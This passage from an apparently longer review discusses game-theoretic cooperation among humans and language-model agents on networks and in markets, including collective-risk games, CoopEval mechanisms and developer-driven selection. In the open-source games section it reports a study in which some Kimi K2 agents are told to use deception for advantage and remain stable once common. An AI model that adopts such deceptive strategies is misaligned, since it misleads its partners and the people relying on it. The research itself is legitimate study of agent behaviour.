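The finite-size correction doesn't change which online treatments should succeed. For 24 players, the threshold benefit-to-cost ratios are 2.2 with two neighbours, 5.5 with four and 11 with six. The treatment with a ratio of 6 and four neighbours is just above its threshold, and in a session of 20 players it would be exactly at the threshold. A ratio equal to the number of neighbours is always below the corrected threshold, which fits the decline in cooperation in those treatments.

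However, the three treatments that met the condition also had higher benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) on average, 5.3 compared with 3.3 for the other six, so people may have cooperated more because cooperation achieved more. The difference in final-round cooperation remained significant when the researchers controlled for b/c, but only barely (P = 0.047). The evidence that fixed neighbours matter is stronger than the evidence for a threshold at exactly k.

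The two studies are also hard to compare. Rand and colleagues object that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, so a single unlucky session could have determined the result. But that seems less likely with more than 600 people in each network than in a session of 24. Both experiments also measured how much people cooperated over a limited number of rounds, whereas the theory concerns the chance that cooperation eventually takes over.

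### Copying or reciprocity

A deeper problem is that people may not copy successful neighbours at all. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that players responded to their neighbours' actions, not their neighbours' earnings. Players were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had just cooperated. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) describes the same pattern in other experiments, where people did not copy better-paid neighbours though they could see the payoffs. After defecting, people mostly defected again, whatever their neighbours had done.

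Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), simulated players who behaved this way, mixed with some unconditional cooperators and defectors, cooperated about as much on a network as in a well-mixed population. The language models that Huynh and colleagues tested were similar in that they followed their own previous action more closely than their partner's.

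Reciprocity could explain why b/c and k mattered to the players that Rand and colleagues studied, since it could produce the same threshold without any copying based on payoffs. Suppose a person's chance of cooperating equals the share of their neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. If you cooperate, you raise that share by 1/k for each of your k neighbours. On average, this gives you one extra cooperating neighbour in the next round, which is worth b, at a cost of kc. The benefit therefore exceeds the cost if b/c is above k.

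Rand and colleagues answer the general objection by pointing out that cooperation declined in earlier experiments that also had fixed neighbours. This is not decisive, because most of those experiments had benefit-to-cost ratios at which this kind of reciprocity wouldn't benefit players either. A better test would use a ratio above k and show some players only their neighbours' actions and others only their neighbours' payoffs. If copying successful neighbours sustains cooperation, cooperation should survive among players who see payoffs and collapse among those who don't.

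### Language models on networks

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, a study for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, simulates 50 GPT-4o agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma on several networks. Each agent's strategy is a prompt in English, French or Hindi, and the prompts replicate and mutate over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in every language and on every network. It was highest on scale-free networks and fluctuated most on the star and the complete network, where every agent is connected to every other. Populations using French prompts were the most volatile, and those using Hindi prompts drifted towards defection.

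The star and the complete network are also the two on which, in theory, selection can never favour unconditional cooperation. But cooperation persisted on them too, which isn't surprising, because agents in a repeated game can reciprocate. The swings could have a simpler cause. On a star of 50 agents, 49 have the central agent as their only partner, so one change in its strategy affects everyone's payoff at once.

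The study compares topologies and shows that topology matters for these agents. Testing the b/c rule would instead require changing the ratio on a given network and checking whether the outcome reverses at the predicted value. The rule would apply only if agents took new prompts from their neighbours, and even then mutation could obscure its effect.

*Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulates 40 agents on small-world, scale-free and random networks for 50 steps, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Fermi-rule learning from neighbours changes each agent's tendency to cooperate, but so do the agent's own past payoffs and advice from a language model. One part of the advice system proposes an action and another criticises it.

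Cooperation peaked at 80% and recovered within eight steps after the researchers forced 15% of the agents to defect. A version in which the language model alone updated the agents' behaviour reached only 55% cooperation and didn't respond to the disruption. Small-world networks produced the most cooperation and the most equal payoffs. Payoffs were much less equal in scale-free networks because hubs earned so much.

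The b/c > k rule, which De Curtò and de Zarzà cite as background, can't explain this cooperation. For these payoffs, the general form of the b/c ratio is 7/3, which is below the average of about five or six neighbours per agent. The neighbour-copying part of the update also uses the Fermi rule, under which a network gives no advantage to one-shot cooperators when selection is weak. The cooperation therefore probably comes largely from the other two parts of the update.

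A threshold in the results also supports this reading. Populations settled at low cooperation if agents' average initial tendency to cooperate was below about 35%, and at high cooperation if it was above. The replicator equation has no such threshold for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Language-model advice also raised cooperation by 10 percentage points over the best comparison system without a language model.

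One study found that scale-free networks were best, and the other found that small-world networks were. The studies use different games and different ways of changing strategies, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking. The networks that de Curtò and de Zarzà compare also differ slightly in their average number of neighbours, which is itself important in the theory.

One could test the rule more directly by giving each agent a fixed prompt to cooperate or defect in a donation game. At each step, a randomly chosen agent's model would see its neighbours' prompts and earnings and adopt one of those prompts. In the earlier example with 500 agents and four neighbours each, with half of the agents cooperating at the start, cooperation should take over in about 62% of runs at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6 and 38% at a ratio of 2, if models respond to payoffs as weakly as the example assumes.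 About 130 runs would usually be enough to tell either figure from 50%. Starting from a lone cooperator, it would take roughly 18,000 runs to tell a takeover rate of 0.3% from one of 0.2%. Recording which prompts the models choose would also show whether they copy successful neighbours or, like most people in these experiments, respond more to what their neighbours do than to what they earn.

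## Mixtures of different developers' models, and agents that do not imitate

Deployed language models don't usually copy each other's strategies. Their behaviour can change because they respond to their payoffs, because customers switch to a competitor, or because developers release new versions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists selection pressures among its main risk factors. How those pressures work depends on which of these processes causes the change.

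### Models that contribute whatever the risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* tests whether models adjust their behaviour by themselves when the stakes change. It uses a ten-round game in which six players start with 40 units each. Every round, each player pays 0, 2 or 4 units towards a group target of 120. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses what they have left with probability p. Splitting the target equally leaves each player with 20 units, while if no one contributes, each is left with an expected 40(1 − p). The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 when p is above it.

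The study covers 3,950 games with five models. In 550 of them, six copies of one model played together at 11 risk levels from 0 to 1:

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Payoff lost compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
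| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

All the models except Grok contributed about 20 units at every positive risk level. Grok kept contributing long after its groups had reached the target. Qwen usually contributed 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups just missed the target. In the original experiment with people, half the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

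In separate calls, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which plan paid more and changed their answer with the risk, but when playing they contributed the same amount regardless of the risk. This may be partly due to the prompt, in which the group "must" reach the target and the player is given no goal. Under a more neutral prompt, in which only the player's own cash mattered, contributions at zero risk fell to 0.3 units for Claude, 1.4 for Gemini and 4.8 for Qwen. Even then, only GPT contributed little at 10% risk (7.7 units) and the full share at 90% (20.1).

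The models responded to their partners, but not in the way that earned them the most. When each played with five scripted partners who always paid the same amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models paid, and risk explained at most 5%. With partners who never paid anything, Qwen paid an average of 12.1 units after the target could no longer be reached.

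These results are a problem for theories in which players adjust their own behaviour to earn more. They are less of a problem for the replicator equation and the Moran process, which treat each strategy as a fixed rule that selection makes more or less common. Such a rule can react to partners and ignore the stakes. If the risk fell from 90% to 10%, these models would probably keep contributing until someone replaced or reprompted them. However, the evidence comes from one model per developer, mostly small or without extended reasoning, and from ten games per condition. Stronger models might adapt more.

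### Letting customers choose

Customers could supply the selection that the models don't. To study this, the researchers seated every pair of models together in every split from one to five seats. They then used the payoffs in a rare-mutation chain under the Fermi rule with β = 1. A population of six agents is a single table, while a population of 30 meets at random tables of six:

| Risk | Six agents: most common model | Target reached | 30 agents: most common model | Target reached |
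|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Qwen (89% of the time) | 9% | Qwen (100%) | 0% |
| 50% | Qwen (66%) | 28% | Gemini (100%) | 100% |
| 90% | Qwen (47%) | 47% | Gemini (100%) | 100% |

Population size matters here for the same reason that extortioners do well only in very small populations. At 90% risk, a lone Qwen agent in a group with five Gemini agents often skips the last payment, and the whole group misses the target. Qwen then earns 9.5 on average and the Gemini agents in its group earn 9.2. In a population of six, these are the only agents to copy, so Qwen is slightly ahead and has a 26% chance of taking over, compared with a neutral 17%. In a population of 30, the other 24 Gemini agents play in groups without Qwen and earn 20 each. This raises the Gemini average to 18.1, and Qwen practically never takes over. Even in a population of seven, the Gemini average is 11.0, which is higher than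 Qwen's.

With the same payoffs, the replicator equation predicts that Gemini will take over any mix of these two models that starts with more than about 12% Gemini. The equation therefore predicts the outcome well for 30 agents at this risk level, but poorly for a single table.

Selection is very strong in these calculations, because payoffs run up to 40 and a customer copies another agent over 99% of the time when that agent earns 5 more. With weaker selection (β = 0.1), no model held the six-agent population more than 34% of the time. The winner also depends on which other models are available. Without Qwen, GPT-5.6 Luna wins at a single table at all three risk levels.

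### Cooperation when partners change

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether different rules of interaction could make selfish models cooperate. The six model variants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, each told to maximise its own points. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other's price.

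The researchers added one of four mechanisms to each game:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with probability 80%.
- Reputation: partners change every round, and each player sees what its current partner did in recent rounds. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation: players propose and vote on a mediator, which then acts for anyone who delegates to it.
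- Contracts: players propose and vote on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In the table, 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after 1,000 steps of a discrete replicator equation, starting from equal shares of the six variants:

| Mechanism | Equal mix | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
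| Reputation | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the only variant that still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favours variants that cooperate reliably with each other. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run the replicator equation for reputation because each player's payoff depends on the whole group, which rules out a table of payoffs between models. Their finding that selection increases cooperation therefore doesn't cover reputation, the setting where cooperation was weakest.

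The change from fixed to varying partners reduced cooperation in every game. These percentages come from converting the published payoffs to the same scale:

| Game | Repetition | Reputation | Reputation, fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 89% | 67% | 43% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| Public goods | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 36% | 4% | 2% |

Theory doesn't require this fall, since Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among rational players, as long as future rounds are likely enough and, for reputation, players see the fuller record. But in the first round with changing partners, all the models except the Gemini variants defected 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Later, the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who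 had no record. Reciprocity almost never appeared in their stated reasons, while uncertainty about the other players appeared in 58% of them.

Tewolde and colleagues add that free-riding may be easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few defectors can reduce cooperation across the whole group. Cooperation was also higher with shorter histories, so more information seemed to hurt it. In the donor game, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous when it could see further back, but all agents there used the same model and inherited strategies.

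A finite population might not reach the 99% that the replicator equation predicts for repetition. In the repeated public goods game, the best variant initially earns 1.20 per round and the worst earns 1.14. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, a user of the worst would copy a user of the best only 51.5% of the time. With a few dozen users, drift would at first matter more than such small differences and could remove a good cooperator. This is an inference, because Tewolde and colleagues did not simulate finite populations. They also ran each match-up only three times, so the order of the middle variants is uncertain.

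### Agents that read each other's code

Agents might also come to trust a partner by reading its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had agents write programs that receive the opponent's program as input. All the agents used Kimi K2, but one type was told to maximise its payoff, another to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third to use deception where it helped. The agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code and results.

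The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the agents were rewriting their programs in response to past behaviour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid, including coins that belong to the other player, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative and deceptive types were each stable once common.

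A finite population would probably change the second conclusion more than the first. If payoff maximisers earn the most in nearly every mix, chance might eliminate a lone newcomer of that type, but selection would favour the next one too. If there are two stable states, chance can move a small population from one to the other. If new types keep arriving, the population would spend most of its time in whichever state is harder to leave. In a large population under weak selection, that would be the cooperative state if the share above which the cooperative type earns more than the deceptive type is below one half. This threshold is uncertain because the payoffs come from only ten runs per pairing.

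### Fixed AI policies among people who adapt

AI policies might also stay fixed, by law or by design, while the people around them change. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) simulates a well-mixed population of 1,024 human players, who play the public goods game in groups of five with multiplier r. Each player has a probability of contributing one unit, and successful players pass this probability on, with occasional mutation, over 10,000 generations. AI agents replace a fraction ρ of each player's four partners.

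In the first version, AI agents must always contribute. This doesn't make people contribute more, because contributing still raises a person's own payoff only if r is above 5, whatever the others do. The mandate does raise people's payoffs, though. With r = 3 and two AI agents in the group, a defector whose human partners also defect earns 1.2 instead of nothing.

In the second version, players set the AI agents' behaviour, and they evolve to make the agents contribute while continuing to defect themselves. This result depends on the agents' contributions not being deducted from the players' payoffs. If they were deducted, each contributed unit would return only r/5 to the player who supplied it, and players would presumably make the agents defect too.

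In the third version, AI agents copy the player's own probability of contributing. A player who contributes now gets back r/5 from their own unit and another r/5 from each of the 4ρ agents that contribute with them, on average. For k partners, contributing pays if

$$r\ge\frac{k+1}{\rho k+1}.$$

With four partners, the required multiplier falls quickly as AI agents become more common:

| Share of partners who are AI agents | Multiplier needed |
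|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 75% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 |

The simulations agree with the formula, which is the condition BR > C from the section on group size, with ρ as the assortment R. Mimicry works because contributors end up among other contributors, even though the groups form at random.

Hintze and Adami acknowledge that real agents couldn't copy people perfectly, and that payoffs are only part of what drives human behaviour. In the model, nobody loses anything when an AI agent contributes. If companies owned the agents and had to pay for their contributions, a company could earn more by replacing its mimic with a defector whenever r is below 5, unless other agents mimicked its agent in turn. The model shows what a mimicry rule could do if enforced, but companies might not adopt one voluntarily.

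The result for mandated cooperation also depends on the game. When a group has to reach a target, generous agents can reduce what others contribute. In the collective-risk games, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 18.7 units on average when grouped with one Grok agent and 10.5 with five. Gemini's average fell from 19.5 to 14.6. Generous agents could also help a group reach a target it would otherwise miss. Five Qwen agents with one Grok agent reached the target in 25 of 30 games, while six Qwen agents never did at the same risk levels. In a repeated game, agents that always contribute might also encourage conditional cooperators, an effect that Hintze and Adami's one-shot model can't represent.

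### One release changes many agents

In the simulations so far, users generally switch one at a time, as the 512 users did in the study of large and small groups, but a developer's new release can change thousands of agents overnight. This resembles synchronous updating on a grid, but the agents that change together share a developer and may be scattered across the population. No experiment here tests such releases, so the rest of this section is inference from the earlier models.

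In a population of 1,000 agents that always defect, playing ten-round matches with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat's invasion threshold is about 6%. Under the Moran process with β = 1, a single tit-for-tat agent has a 0.07% chance of taking over. If 100 such agents appear one after another, each after the last has died out, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 7%. If one developer converts 100 agents at once, the chance is about 94%, because they start as 10% of the population, above the threshold.

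A release can destroy cooperation in the same way. In groups of 64, strict reciprocators must make up about 95% of the population to do better than defectors. A developer that supplies 6% of the agents could push them below that level with a single release that makes its agents defect. Reciprocity between pairs is much safer, because in the ten-round game tit-for-tat keeps its advantage until about 94% of agents defect.

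Large releases can also prevent a population from settling at a mixture. The snowdrift game with the usual payoffs has a resting point at one third cooperators. If two developers supply half the agents each, and each gives all its own agents the same fixed action, the only possible shares of cooperators are 0%, 50% and 100%. The population could still reach one third if the developers had their agents randomise or let customers choose different settings.

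### Few developers behind many agents

A million agents that run on a handful of models can behave like a much smaller population. Biologists use the term effective population size for the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of drift. One way to apply this to AI agents is to suppose that each developer independently gives all its agents a cooperative policy with probability x. If developer j supplies a share $s_j$ of the agents, the variance of the cooperative share is $x(1-x)\sum_j s_j^2$. With N independent agents it would be $x(1-x)/N$, so

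$$N_e=\frac{1}{\sum_j s_j^2}.$$

For market shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, $N_e$ is 3.3, regardless of the number of agents. When x is one half, the standard deviation of the cooperative share is 27 percentage points, compared with 0.05 percentage points for a million independent agents.

Customers write their own prompts, so agents from the same developer won't behave identically. If the correlation between them is $c$, the effective size is about $1/(c\sum_j s_j^2)$ when there are very many agents. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives an effective size of 33 in this example. The real correlation is hard to guess. With identical prompts, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid exactly 2 units in every round in 99.7% of cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 17%. Changing the prompt also altered how most of the models behaved when the risk was zero.

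Some results for small populations don't apply when only the effective size is small, because an agent can then meet many copies of itself. For example, consider four developers with equal shares that copy each other's policies by the Moran process with β = 1, and whose agents play the ten-round game with random partners. If one developer switches from always-defect to tit-for-tat, a quarter of its agents' partners also play tit-for-tat, well above the 6% threshold. Its agents average 14.25 while the others average 11, and tit-for-tat has a 40% chance of taking over. The chance was 26% in a population of just four agents, where a lone tit-for-tat agent has no copy of itself to meet.

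Bad policies can spread more easily too. If all four developers use tit-for-tat and one switches to always-defect, defection takes over about 10% of the time. In a population of 1,000 separate agents, a lone defector would almost never take over.

The outcome also depends on who compares the agents' payoffs. In the one-shot donation game with random partners, suppose a developer with market share s makes all its agents cooperate. Each agent gives up c and receives b from a fraction s of its partners, so its average payoff changes by sb − c. If b is three times c, a developer with more than a third of the market raises its customers' earnings. But rivals' defecting agents gain sb and give up nothing, so they earn more than the cooperators. A developer that trains its model on its own customers' average earnings might therefore keep the cooperative policy, while customers who compare agents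 across developers would move to a rival that defects.
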